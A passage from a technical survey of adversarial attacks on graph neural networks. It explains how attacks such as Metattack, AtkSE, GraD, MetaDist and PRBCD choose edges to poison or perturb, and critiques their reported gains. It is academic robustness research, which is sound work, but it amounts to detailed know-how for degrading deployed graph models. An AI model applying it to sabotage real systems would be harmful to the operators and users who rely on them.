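*A Hard Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that uses only the victim's predicted labels. *EvA* describes it as estimating gradients from small changes. It argues that the attack can at best match PRBCD, which has the exact gradient, and that it doesn't scale well even to graphs of a few thousand nodes. The first criticism is reasonable if both attacks use the gradient in the same way, because an estimated gradient has the faults of the exact one. But it matters less to an attacker who sees only labels and so can't run PRBCD on the victim.

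Gradient estimation is much less useful for poisoning. The attacker needs to know how an edge affects the victim after retraining, which querying the deployed model doesn't measure. An attacker who trains a surrogate instead can usually differentiate through it. Estimation would help mainly if the surrogate contained a step with no derivative.

#### Measuring deletions in a search system

The same distinction matters for *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, which Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues submitted to a 2026 conference. Their attack deletes some of a target's edges to lower its rank in search results. They call it graph poisoning, but they describe no retraining of the victim, so in this report's terms it is closer to evasion.

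The attacker observes the target's score, which measures how well the target matches the queries it should appear for. The attacker then deletes the target's edges one at a time and records how far the score falls each time. A target with 10 edges requires 11 measurements. Next, the attacker samples several small subgraphs around the target and trains a separate model to predict each edge's measured effect from the edge's surroundings. The attacker averages these predictions over the subgraphs and deletes the edges with the highest averages.

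Hosseini and colleagues compared their attack with seven others on three datasets and two retrieval models. With budgets of one to five edge deletions, theirs lowered the target's rank most in all 30 comparisons. With five deletions on PubMed, the average rank demotion was 76.8 for one retrieval model and 81.1 for the other. The next best attack, deleting edges to low-degree neighbours, gave 27.6 and 25.0.

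These comparisons leave out an obvious baseline. The attacker has already measured the effect of deleting each of the target's edges, so they could rank the edges by those measurements without training a scorer. The scorer might help by smoothing out quirks of the local neighbourhood, or by predicting effects for new targets without more queries, but the experiments don't show how much it improves on ranking by the measurements alone.

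Several of the competing attacks are also poorly suited to the task. Nettack, for instance, tries to change a node's class, which doesn't necessarily lower its position in search results. On PubMed with one of the retrieval models, both Nettack's deletions and random deletions raised the target's rank.

PEANUT, the node-injection attack by Kohli and Sikdar, needs far less access to the victim model, only a single query before it changes the graph, but it too is an evasion attack.

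### Choosing nodes by random walks

Some attacks use no victim output at all. Ma and colleagues choose which nodes to alter by imagining walkers who start at every node and repeatedly move to a random neighbour or stay where they are. The matrix M holds the probabilities of each move. For a GNN with L layers, the importance of node i is

I_i = Σ_j [M^L]_ji

The importance of node i is the sum, over all starting nodes, of the probability that a random walker is at i after L steps. If four papers form a chain, 1–2–3–4, then after two steps the middle papers have importance 1.19 and the end papers 0.81. An attacker who could alter one paper's features would choose paper 2 or 3.

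The formula works because a GNN passes information along the same paths as the random walk. Ma and colleagues use a version of the GCN that averages over neighbours, in which row j of M^L describes how strongly each node's features affect node j. Under simplifying assumptions about the labels and activation functions, they prove that the expected first-order change in the loss is proportional to I_i, so the attacker can use the random walk in place of a gradient they can't calculate.

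#### Why the loss rose more than the errors

Altering the highest-scoring nodes greatly increased the victim model's loss. The loss rose almost linearly with the strength of the feature changes, as the theory predicts, but the number of errors soon lagged behind the loss.

The loss is part of the reason. Ma and colleagues use the gap between the highest class score and the true class's score, which is zero for a correctly classified node and grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more certain. An attack can therefore raise the total loss by widening this gap for nodes that are already misclassified. Cross-entropy caused a similar problem in EvA's search.

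The chosen nodes also overlap in their effects. A strong change to one node may mislead all its neighbours, so altering a second node nearby achieves little. Suppose node A can cause 10 errors and node B can cause 9, 8 of which A also causes. Node C can cause only 5, but A causes none of them. A fixed ranking chooses A and B, which together cause 11 errors, while A and C would cause 15.

Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. Ma and colleagues prove that the error rate is approximately submodular under assumptions about overlapping effects and strong changes. For these functions, repeatedly choosing the node that adds the most is guaranteed to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

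Their improved attack therefore corrects the importance scores greedily to account for the nodes already chosen. In the example above, B would lose most of its value once A was chosen, so C would come next. They report that this correction significantly increases the error rate of common GNNs. But the attack still used information from inside the victim model to decide how to change the features.

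### Choosing edges from the graph alone

*Structack* (2021) links dissimilar nodes that, surprisingly, have low centrality, meaning they are not well connected or otherwise prominent in the graph. It reports that such structural attacks can approach the performance of attacks that use more information, with less computation.

The GCN formula helps explain why low-degree nodes are good choices. A new edge between two papers that each had one link gets a weight of 1/3, because each paper now has two links and a self-link. Between two papers that each had 20 links, the weight is only 1/22, about a seventh as much.

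The random-walk attack by Ma and colleagues tends to favour well-connected nodes because it alters a node's features, and the change spreads more widely from such nodes. Structack favours nodes with few connections because it adds edges, and a new edge has the most effect where there are few others to dilute it.

#### Spectral attacks

Spectral attacks alter edges to change the eigenvalues or eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the nodes that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. A model that multiplies by the matrix twice scales that pattern by λ². Changing the eigenvalues therefore changes how information spreads through the graph, whatever labels the model later learns.

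For a symmetric adjacency matrix with eigenvector u of length 1, adding an edge between i and j changes the eigenvalue by approximately

Δλ ≈ 2·u_i·u_j

Deleting an edge reverses the sign. Once the attacker has calculated the eigenvectors, this gives a quick score for every possible flip.

A chain of three nodes shows the limits of the approximation. Its largest eigenvalue is √2 (about 1.41), and the formula predicts that deleting either edge will lower it by 0.71. The first deletion actually lowers it by 0.41 and the second by 1. The two errors cancel here, but in general a fixed score can't account for how one flip changes the effect of the next.

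Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) and Chang, Rong and colleagues (2020) published early attacks of this kind on node embeddings. According to Ma and colleagues, neither attack needs the victim's predictions, but both need access to node embeddings. If so, an attacker who knows only the graph could not use either one.

In *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim and can't query it. They treat different GNNs as versions of a general graph filter and look for the edge flips that most change the filter's output. To make the search manageable, they rewrite the objective in terms of eigenvalues and approximate how flips change them. Their approximation accounts for interactions between flips, which they say the two earlier attacks ignore.

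Structural attacks can poison a graph without retraining a model for each choice, because their scores depend on the graph, not trained weights. But they avoid the bilevel problem by leaving training out of the calculation. An edge can greatly change how information spreads without causing any misclassification, and the victim may learn weights that compensate for it.

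## Why can the gradient pick the wrong edge?

A gradient-based attack uses derivatives to choose the edge flip that should do the most damage, but the chosen flip may do little harm or even help the victim. This can happen because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge, while a flip adds or removes the whole edge. Other mistakes come from the surrogate model, the loss the attack tries to increase, or choosing edges one at a time. Most of these other mistakes would remain even if the attacker could measure the effect of every flip exactly.

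### A small change is not a flip

Suppose that giving an absent edge the strength a changes the victim's loss by

a − 1.5a²

The slope of the loss is 1 − 3a, which is +1 at a = 0, so the edge looks harmful. But the slope turns negative once a passes 1/3, and adding the whole edge (a = 1) changes the loss by −0.5, which helps the victim. A second edge that changed the loss by 0.5a would raise it by 0.5 when fully added, but the attack would pass over that edge because its slope at a = 0 is only half as steep.

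The normalisation in a GCN makes the loss nonlinear in edge strength in a similar way, though less drastically. Between two nodes of degree 2 (counting self-links), an edge of strength a gets the weight a/(2 + a). Extrapolating from the slope at a = 0 gives a full edge (a = 1) a weight of 0.5, but its actual weight is 0.33. Between two nodes of degree 21, the corresponding values are 0.048 and 0.045. The gradient therefore overstates the weight of a new edge most where nodes have few links, which is also where new edges tend to matter most.

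Attacks that search through fractional edges, such as PGD, have the same problem when they convert the result to a real graph. In the example, the loss is highest at a = 1/3, where it has risen by 0.17. A real graph can't contain a third of an edge, so the attack must either leave the loss unchanged or lower it by 0.5.

### Flips that change each other's effect

Now suppose that two absent edges with strengths a and b change the loss by

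a + b − 3ab

Adding either edge alone raises the loss by 1, but adding both lowers it by 1. Both slopes start at +1, so an attack that chose several edges from one gradient would add both. Metattack avoids this by recomputing the gradient after each flip. After it adds the first edge (a = 1), the slope for the second edge is −2, so it does not add that edge.

Recomputing the gradient doesn't help in the opposite case. If the loss changes by 3ab − a − b, each edge alone lowers it by 1, but together they raise it by 1. Both slopes are negative at the start, so a greedy attack never adds the first edge. Exact scores would give the same result, because the first flip does no harm without the second. In the four-paper graph, deleting 3–4 also achieves nothing until the attacker adds 2–3.

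PGD can take some interactions into account because it changes all the edges together. If the loss is a + b − 3ab, PGD would raise both edges equally until they reached 1/3, where both slopes are zero. The loss would then have risen by only 1/3, although adding one whole edge would raise it by 1. Drawing random whole graphs can find this better change, since each draw has a 4 in 9 chance of containing exactly one of the two edges.

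Edge changes often interact in a GCN because edges at the same node reduce each other's weight. If a node has degree 2, adding one edge raises its degree to 3. Adding a second raises it to 4 and cuts the first new edge's weight by 13%. Different changes can also cause some of the same errors, as in the random-walk attack by Ma and colleagues.

### AtkSE: averaging the gradient along the flip

In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) plot the gradients of four edges as their strength goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at the current state overstates the average gradient over the whole flip for three of the edges and understates it for the fourth. This confirms that the error occurs, but four examples can't show how often it makes an attack choose the wrong edge.

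Their attack, AtkSE, replaces the slope at the current state with an estimate of the average slope:

g_uv = ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂a_uv) da_uv ≈ λ · Σ (∂L/∂a_uv at a_uv = λ, 2λ, …, 1)

With λ = 0.2, AtkSE takes the gradient at strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For a − 1.5a², these gradients are 0.4, −0.2, −0.8, −1.4 and −2, which average −0.8. The true change is −0.5, so the estimate is too low, but it has the right sign and the attack would not add the edge.

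Averaging for every pair of nodes would take too long, so AtkSE first uses the ordinary gradient to choose 64 candidates. This screening can miss good edges. For example, if an edge with weight a changes the loss by −0.2a + 1.2a², adding it fully (a = 1) raises the loss by 1, but the slope at a = 0 is negative, so the edge never becomes a candidate.

The integral of the slope over a flip equals the loss after the flip minus the loss before it. Instead of averaging slopes, an attacker could get the exact value by flipping each candidate and computing the loss once for each, much as Nettack does for a single target. AtkSE can process 16 candidates at a time, so it needs 20 gradient computations instead of 64 loss evaluations. This probably saves little computation, because a gradient takes more work to compute than a loss.

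Processing candidates together also brings back interactions between edges, since AtkSE measures each edge's gradient while the other 15 are partly flipped. Liu and colleagues argue that this causes little error because edges drawn from so many possible pairs rarely share a node. But the candidates are the highest-scoring pairs, which tend to cluster around the training nodes, so they probably share nodes more often than random pairs do.

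AtkSE keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while it varies an edge, so the average estimates the flip's effect on an already trained model and leaves out how retraining would change the weights. It also doesn't account for later flips. In the a + b − 3ab example, the average slope for each edge alone is still +1.

#### Noise from the surrogate

Even an accurate gradient describes only one trained surrogate, and retraining it from different random weights gives a different gradient. Liu and colleagues retrained their surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The averages were about 0.004 and 0.007, and flipping the second edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the first edge higher. This example shows that the ranking can change, but not how often it changes among the top candidate pairs.

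Averaging over several surrogates would reduce this noise but multiply the training time. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the previous round's running total to each new gradient. If the graph hardly changed between rounds, this would eventually reduce the noise about as much as averaging nine independent training runs. But the older gradients were computed before the latest flips, so an edge that has become useless to flip can keep a high total for several rounds.

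AtkSE uses the running total only to pick 64 candidate pairs. It then chooses among them with weights from a single training run, so an outdated total can't determine the chosen edge by itself, but noise from random initialisation still affects the final choice.

Small changes to node features also alter the gradient. On Citeseer, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 visibly changed the gradient of an example edge. AtkSE therefore averages the gradients from five noisy copies of the features before it selects candidates.

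#### How much does AtkSE gain?

With a 5% budget, AtkSE lowered a retrained GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.7% to 73.7%, while Meta-Self lowered it to 75.8%. On Cora-ML, AtkSE lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 74.0%, and Meta-Self lowered it to 76.2%. Across four datasets and two kinds of victim model, AtkSE lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points more than Meta-Self.

Only part of this gain comes from averaging along the flip. Without that step and its accompanying candidate selection, accuracy was 74.6% on Cora and 75.3% on Cora-ML, so together they lowered accuracy by about one point. Without the running total, accuracy under AtkSE was 1.5 points higher on Cora and 0.7 points higher on Cora-ML.

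### Spending the budget on nodes that are already wrong

The number of errors has no useful derivative because it changes only when a prediction flips. An untargeted gradient attack therefore raises a proxy loss, a differentiable quantity that should rise when errors do. Metattack uses cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a node whose original class has probability p.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can end up choosing edge flips that cause no new errors. Suppose there are two classes, and the attacker can lower the predicted probability of the true class either from 0.2 to 0.1 for one node or from 0.6 to 0.45 for another. The first option raises the loss by 0.69 but changes no prediction, because the node was already misclassified. The second causes a new error but raises the loss by only 0.29.

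*Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) traces the wrong choice of edge to the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p, the probability the model assigns to a node's label. The derivative has magnitude 1/p, so it is 10 for a node with p = 0.1 and 2.5 for one with p = 0.4. As an attack lowers a node's p, the node gains influence over which edge the attack picks next, so the attack keeps returning to that node.

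Their explanation is right about the direction of the bias but overstates its size. Softmax makes probabilities near 0 hard to lower further, which offsets most of the effect of 1/p. The loss responds to each node's softmax inputs in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.9 for one node and 0.6 for the other. By this measure, the node with the lower probability has 1.5 times the influence of the other, not four times.

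The GraD attack multiplies each node's loss by p, the node's predicted probability for its original class, and treats that p as a constant. This cancels the factor 1/p in the gradient and amounts to replacing the cross-entropy with the probability itself, so the attack tries to lower the sum of these probabilities over the nodes.

The tanh-margin loss, which PRBCD uses, corrects the same problem in another way. For a node with original class y and scores z, it is

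−tanh( z_y − max over c ≠ y of z_c )

The expression in brackets is the margin by which the original class leads. Tanh is steep around zero and nearly flat far from it, so the loss changes most for nodes near the boundary between two classes.

The table shows how strongly a node affects the gradient under each loss when there are two classes. Each number is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives with respect to the two scores. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) gives the formulas as 2(1 − p) for cross-entropy and 2p(1 − p) for GraD.

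| Probability of the original class | Cross-entropy | GraD | Tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (misclassified) | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% (undecided) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 90% (correctly classified) | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which edge ranks first. Cross-entropy gives the misclassified node nine times the influence of the correctly classified one. GraD and the tanh-margin loss give the most influence to the undecided node, where a small change is most likely to flip its prediction.

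If the attacker only wanted to maximise the number of surrogate errors, a good proxy loss would ignore nodes the surrogate already misclassifies and favour the remaining nodes closest to the boundary. Cross-entropy would do both if the attacker left out the misclassified nodes. But a poisoner has a reason to keep pushing some of those nodes further past the boundary, because the victim will learn somewhat different weights and may correctly classify a node that the surrogate only just gets wrong.

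GraD uses the same linear surrogate as Metattack and the same rule for choosing edges, so its experiments mostly isolate the effect of the loss. With a 5% budget and a retrained GCN, they gave these accuracies:

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 84.0% | 69.9% | 95.4% |
| Meta-Self | 75.8% | 76.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |
| GraD | 71.4% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 69.5% |

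GraD also did the most damage in seven of eight tests on two other architectures, GAT and GraphSAGE. It is slightly faster than Meta-Self, taking 200 seconds on Cora compared with 210.

The victims' predictions support the explanation. After Meta-Self, many nodes had very high or very low probabilities for their original class. GraD left fewer nodes at both extremes, as we would expect if it used less of the budget on nodes that were already misclassified and more on nodes that were still classified correctly.

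### Flips that cluster around training nodes

Meta-gradients also favour edges near the training nodes. Zhan and Pei ran Metattack on Cora with a 20% budget and found that it flipped more edges between training nodes than the original graph had there.

*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* counts the edges each attack flipped on Citeseer, with 10% of the nodes labelled and a 5% budget. Of Metattack's roughly 182 flips, 177 added or removed an edge between a labelled node and an unlabelled one. On average, fewer than one flip was between two unlabelled nodes, although such pairs make up about 81% of all pairs. AtkSE and GraD show almost the same pattern, so their repairs don't remove this bias. PGD, which doesn't differentiate through training, made about two thirds of its flips between unlabelled nodes.

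The cause is the part of the meta-gradient that comes through training. The surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes, so an edge far from all of them has no effect on the learned weights. In the Citeseer measurements, the direct effect of an edge on the predictions was similar for every kind of node pair, but the effect through training was much larger when at least one node had a label. Fixing the surrogate's weights moved more flips to unlabelled pairs but also made the attack considerably weaker.

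This bias is partly justified, because changing the neighbours of training nodes is an efficient way to corrupt the weights. Zhan and Pei tested this with DICE, which chooses edges at random within its class rules. Forcing DICE to change edges in and around the training set made little difference with a small budget, but raised the error rate by 56% with a 50% budget.

The attack depends on the attacker knowing which nodes the operator will train on. Zhan and Pei poisoned Cora with Metattack, then trained a GCN on the validation nodes instead of the training nodes. This change raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.6% to 81.2% with a 10% attack budget, and from 55.9% to 80.5% with a 20% budget.

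#### BBGA spreads the flips

BBGA, Zhan and Pei's own attack, uses cluster numbers as labels and assumes the attacker doesn't know which nodes are in the training set. It divides all the nodes into five groups and trains the surrogate on each group in turn, measuring the attack loss on the other four. Each pair of nodes gets a meta-gradient score from every group. BBGA excludes pairs whose scores have a standard deviation above the median, because their effect depends too heavily on which nodes are used for training. It then adds up the five scores for each remaining pair.

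This cut-off can also exclude good edges. It limits the absolute spread of the scores, so a pair with large scores in all five groups may fail while a pair with five tiny scores passes. Even so, the attack on Cora was weaker without the cut-off, and weaker still when the attack used only one randomly chosen group for each flip.

The flips no longer clustered around the training set, but the extra damage was modest. With a 20% budget on Cora, BBGA raised a GCN's error to 23.9%. A version of Metattack that used the same cluster labels but trained on only one group reached 22.6%, and random additions reached 21.3%.

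Metattack reached 44.1% with the same budget when it had the true training labels. Some of that difference comes from BBGA's poorer labels and its ban on linking very dissimilar papers, so it doesn't measure how much spreading the flips weakens the attack, though it does show how much a poisoner can gain by knowing the training set.

#### Metacon lets unlabelled nodes affect training

Metacon, the attack in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, keeps the training labels and adds a second loss for the unlabelled nodes. It makes a randomly altered copy of the graph and trains the surrogate to give each node similar predictions in both versions. One variant, Metacon-S, also pushes different nodes' predictions apart. Metacon-D instead compares the columns of the prediction table, which needs far less memory. With the second loss, edges between unlabelled nodes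 affect the surrogate's weights, so they can contribute to the meta-gradient.

The strength of the attack depends on which extra loss is used to train the surrogate. Training it to reconstruct edges instead also involved the unlabelled nodes, but the resulting attack on Citeseer was weaker than plain Metattack. It left a GCN with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for Metattack and 63.9% for Metacon-D. On Cora, accuracy was 75.3% under Metacon-D and 76.9% under Metattack. Metacon-D also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points more than Metattack on PolBlogs and 0.7 points more on Cora-ML.

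An ordinary victim trains only on labelled nodes, so Metacon's surrogate matches the victim's training less closely than Metattack's does. Metacon still does slightly more damage in these tests, perhaps because the extra loss makes the attack less dependent on a few training nodes.

### Labels from a graph that has changed

Peng and Xu identify two weaknesses in the labels that Meta-Self takes from the clean graph. The first is that the labels ignore uncertainty, so a class with a 51% probability counts as much as one with 99%. The second, which they call stale guidance, is that the attacker never updates the labels, so after many flips the surrogate is training on a heavily modified graph with labels from the clean one.

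It's unclear whether keeping the old labels hurts the attack. Poisoning doesn't change a paper's true topic, and the clean graph is probably the best one to predict it from. But the labels also affect which edges the attack chooses, and labels updated for the current graph may better show which nodes' predictions it can still change.

Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, uses two surrogate models, a teacher and a student. The teacher starts with weights from the clean graph and provides probabilities instead of fixed labels. The student trains on the poisoned graph, and the attack tries to make the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. Training the teacher fully on the poisoned graph would make the two models nearly identical, leaving almost no difference to maximise. Applying the clean teacher to the poisoned graph could give unreliable predictions, because the graph no longer resembles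 the one the teacher was trained on.

The online adaptive teacher (OAT) is a compromise between these options. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the student on the current graph.
2. Move the teacher's weights one small step, using the gradient of the student's training loss at the end of its training.
3. Apply the teacher to the current graph to get new target probabilities.
4. Compute the meta-gradient of the difference between the two models' predictions, and flip the edge with the best score.

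With teacher weights θ_T, student weights θ_S and step size η, the update in the second step is

θ_T ← θ_T − η ∇L_train(θ_S)

The step is small partly because a well-trained student has a small gradient, so the teacher keeps most of what it learned from the clean graph.

With a 5% budget, MetaDist lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 82.8% to 67.2%, compared with 69.5% for GraD and 75.2% for Meta-Self. Removing OAT made the attack weaker on all four datasets:

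| Version of MetaDist | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |
| Teacher's predictions fixed from the start | 68.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% | 76.3% |
| New predictions, but teacher's weights fixed | 69.8% | 59.0% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary KL divergence as the loss | 75.0% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

OAT improves results by about three points on average. Updating the predictions without updating the teacher's weights helped on three datasets but hurt on Cora, which fits the concern about applying a clean model to a poisoned graph.

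The choice of loss has a larger effect. MetaDist maximises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

D(Q‖P) = Σ q_c · ln(q_c / p_c)

The ordinary version swaps q and p and, like cross-entropy, gives the most influence to nodes the model already misclassifies with high confidence. Replacing it with the reverse version improved the attack by about seven points on average.

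However, ordinary KL is a weak baseline because GraD had already addressed the same fault. It is fairer to compare GraD with MetaDist without OAT, which did 1.4 points more damage on average. OAT therefore accounts for about two thirds of MetaDist's lead over GraD, and the new loss and probabilistic labels account for the rest.

The shape of the new loss explains its success better than the size of its gradients. Peng and Xu attribute some of the success to size, as the gradients are more than ten times GraD's for uncertain nodes, but size alone can't explain it because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. With two classes, a node's influence under the new loss is its influence under GraD multiplied by the gap between the student's and teacher's log-odds. If the teacher gives the original class 95%, the influence is 0.93 when the student gives it 10%, 1.47 at 50% and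 0.13 at 90%.

MetaDist thus still pushes nodes that are already misclassified, though less than those on the decision boundary. This is useful if it keeps them misclassified when the victim learns different weights. On Cora and PolBlogs, the victim was usually very confident in the errors MetaDist caused, while its confidence in the errors GraD caused was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Do the repairs work in other researchers' tests?

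The next table shows how much more accuracy each attack removed than Meta-Self did, in percentage points. Each figure is a mean over Cora, Citeseer, PolBlogs and Cora-ML with a GCN as the victim and a 5% budget. A negative number means the repaired attack did less damage.

| Attack | In its own paper | In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* | In Peng and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
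| AtkSE | 2.4 | −3.8 | 2.0 |
| GraD | 4.1 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Metacon-D | 1.4 | Same paper | 1.1 |
| MetaDist | 8.8 | Not tested | Same paper |

AtkSE's result is the least reliable, because it did less damage than Meta-Self on all four datasets in the 2024 tests but more on three of the four in Peng and Xu's. GraD did well in two papers and about as well as Meta-Self in the third. The 2024 tests used only the largest connected part of each graph, but this probably doesn't explain GraD's result. In its own paper, GraD also beat Meta-Self by three to four points on such graphs. Differences in data splits or settings may be responsible. A gain of one or two points in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that a repair works.

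### Which errors come from the gradient itself?

If the attacker could retrain the surrogate after each possible flip and measure the attack loss directly, they would not need a gradient, and the error from treating a full flip as a small change would disappear. Of the errors discussed here, only that one is specific to gradients.

Interactions between flips would remain a problem, because the attacker chooses one flip at a time. Random initialisation would still add noise unless the attacker averaged over several training runs. Cross-entropy would still reward making already wrong predictions worse, as it did in EvA's genetic search, which used no gradients. The search would still rely on outdated labels.

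Most of the bias towards training nodes would probably remain too. Edges near those nodes have more effect on the weights of a surrogate that trains only on labelled nodes, however the attacker measures that effect. Here the gradient reflects a real property of the surrogate's training, but the bias becomes a weakness if the victim trains on different nodes.

Replacing the gradient with another kind of search therefore corrects only some of these mistakes, and an attacker can correct several without replacing it. AtkSE, GraD, BBGA, Metacon and MetaDist all still choose edges by gradient. The largest gains came from GraD and MetaDist, which mainly change the attack's objective. AtkSE's more accurate estimate of a flip's effect gained about one point in its own tests.

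## When is a gradient attack too large or impossible to compute?

A gradient attack may need more memory or time than the attacker has, or the model may contain a step that gives no useful derivative. Since 2019, better algorithms have greatly reduced the memory needed. If a step has no useful derivative, the attacker still needs a smooth substitute for it or a search that doesn't use gradients.

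### A sparse graph has a dense gradient

The 7,981 edges of Cora-ML join only 0.2% of its 3,946,645 pairs of nodes. Software normally stores such a graph as a list of edges, which leaves out the unconnected pairs. An attacker can't leave them out, because each is a possible insertion and the loss has a derivative with respect to it. The four-paper graph has two edges, but its gradient covers all six pairs. Automatic differentiation returns derivatives only for stored values, so the simplest attack stores a value for every pair.

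With n nodes and 32-bit numbers, one full matrix takes 4n² bytes. An edge list needs about 20 bytes per edge:

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Edge list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 32 MB | 0.2 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| Ogbn-Arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Ogbn-Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Ogbn-Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack holds several such matrices in memory at once, including the normalised matrix and the gradient. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed to attack PubMed at around 20 GB, or about 13 full matrices. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, both FGA and PGD ran out of memory on Ogbn-Arxiv.

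This memory limit comes from the usual implementation and can be avoided. In a GCN layer Z = ÂH, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry of Â for nodes u and v is the dot product of two short vectors, row u of ∂L/∂Z and row v of H. With fixed weights, an attacker could compute these products for a few nodes at a time, correct them for the normalisation, and keep only the best pairs. The computation time would still grow with the square of the number of nodes.

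### The extra cost of going through training

Metattack also has to store the training run it differentiates through. Zügner and Günnemann give its memory use as proportional to n² + T·|θ|, where T is the number of training steps and |θ| is the number of weights. On Cora-ML the surrogate has 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 weights, so storing the weights from 100 steps takes only 8 MB.

Actual memory use is far higher. In *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured 22 GB for Metattack on a version of Cora with 2,485 nodes, nearly 900 times the 25 MB that one full matrix takes. Automatic differentiation saves the weights and intermediate results of every training step, and the measured total suggests that these results include several full matrices per step.

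Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary GPU could handle graphs of about 20,000 nodes. To attack PubMed, they used the heuristic that adds up ordinary gradients without storing the training history. With a 5% budget, it raised a GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, while the random baseline DICE reached 15.3%. Against CLN, it did slightly less damage than DICE.

Time is a separate obstacle, because Metattack needs a training run for every flip. With a 5% budget, it needs 399 runs on Cora-ML, 2,216 on PubMed and about 58,000 on Ogbn-Arxiv. Assuming one minute per run, the attack on Ogbn-Arxiv would take about 40 days, even with unlimited memory.

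### PRBCD: searching a small block at a time

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), the attack by Geisler and colleagues, keeps only a random block of node pairs in memory. Like PGD, it gives each pair a number between 0 and 1 for how far the attack has flipped it. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random block of b pairs and set their numbers close to zero.
2. Run the model on the graph with these fractional flips, and compute the derivative of the attack loss with respect to the b numbers.
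3. Move each number in the direction that raises the victim's loss.
4. Project the numbers onto the budget, as PGD does.
5. Keep the pairs whose numbers are above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half the block would stay, drop the lowest numbers until half the block is new.
6. Return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the last block.
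7. Draw whole flips from the final numbers, again as PGD does.

Suppose the budget is one flip and an update gives a block of four pairs the values 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The projection subtracts 0.2 from each value and clips negative results to 0, which leaves 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. PRBCD keeps the first two pairs and replaces the other two with newly drawn pairs.

#### What the block saves and what it misses

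A block of one million pairs takes about 20 MB, compared with 115 GB for the full matrix of Ogbn-Arxiv. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used this block size on that graph, with 200 rounds of resampling and 50 of fine-tuning. The resampling rounds can examine at most 200 million of the 14.3 billion pairs, or 1.4%, so the attack almost certainly misses the single best edge.

But an attacker needs many harmful edges, not the single best one. If one pair in a thousand were useful, each block of a million pairs would contain about a thousand useful ones. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD, which considers every pair, lowered it to 66.2%. Geisler and colleagues found that block size hardly mattered on small graphs but mattered more on large ones, where more rounds could make up for a small block.

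PRBCD is more likely to miss flips that work only in combination, such as deleting 3–4 and adding 2–3 in the four-paper graph. If 2–3 is not in the block, the deletion has a zero derivative and PRBCD will probably discard it.

The block must also be larger than the budget, so memory still grows with the number of flips. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PRBCD to multigraphs, which allow several edges between the same two nodes, and has the same requirement. GR-BCD, a greedy variant by Geisler and colleagues, avoids this requirement by immediately flipping the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. It lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to 62.2%, a slightly larger drop than PRBCD caused, but it rarely reverses a bad choice.

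#### Why the projection needs a particular loss

The projection step in PGD can undo successful flips. Masked cross-entropy, a loss that ignores nodes the model already misclassifies, works well for a greedy attack but didn't help PGD. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, the greedy attack left a GCN with 64.1% accuracy using masked cross-entropy, compared with 73.6% using ordinary cross-entropy. With PGD, the accuracies were 73.6% and 72.0%, respectively.

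Geisler and colleagues attribute this to the fact that once a node is misclassified, its flips no longer receive any gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting from them until the prediction is correct again. The tanh-margin loss still pushes such nodes a little, and PGD reached 66.2% with it. This is one reason PRBCD uses that loss.

#### How far PRBCD scales

On Ogbn-Products, a graph of 2.4 million products, Geisler and colleagues changed about 2% of the edges and pushed the GCN's accuracy below 60%, roughly what a model that ignores edges achieves. They needed a 32 GB GPU, mainly because training the GCN took about 30 GB.

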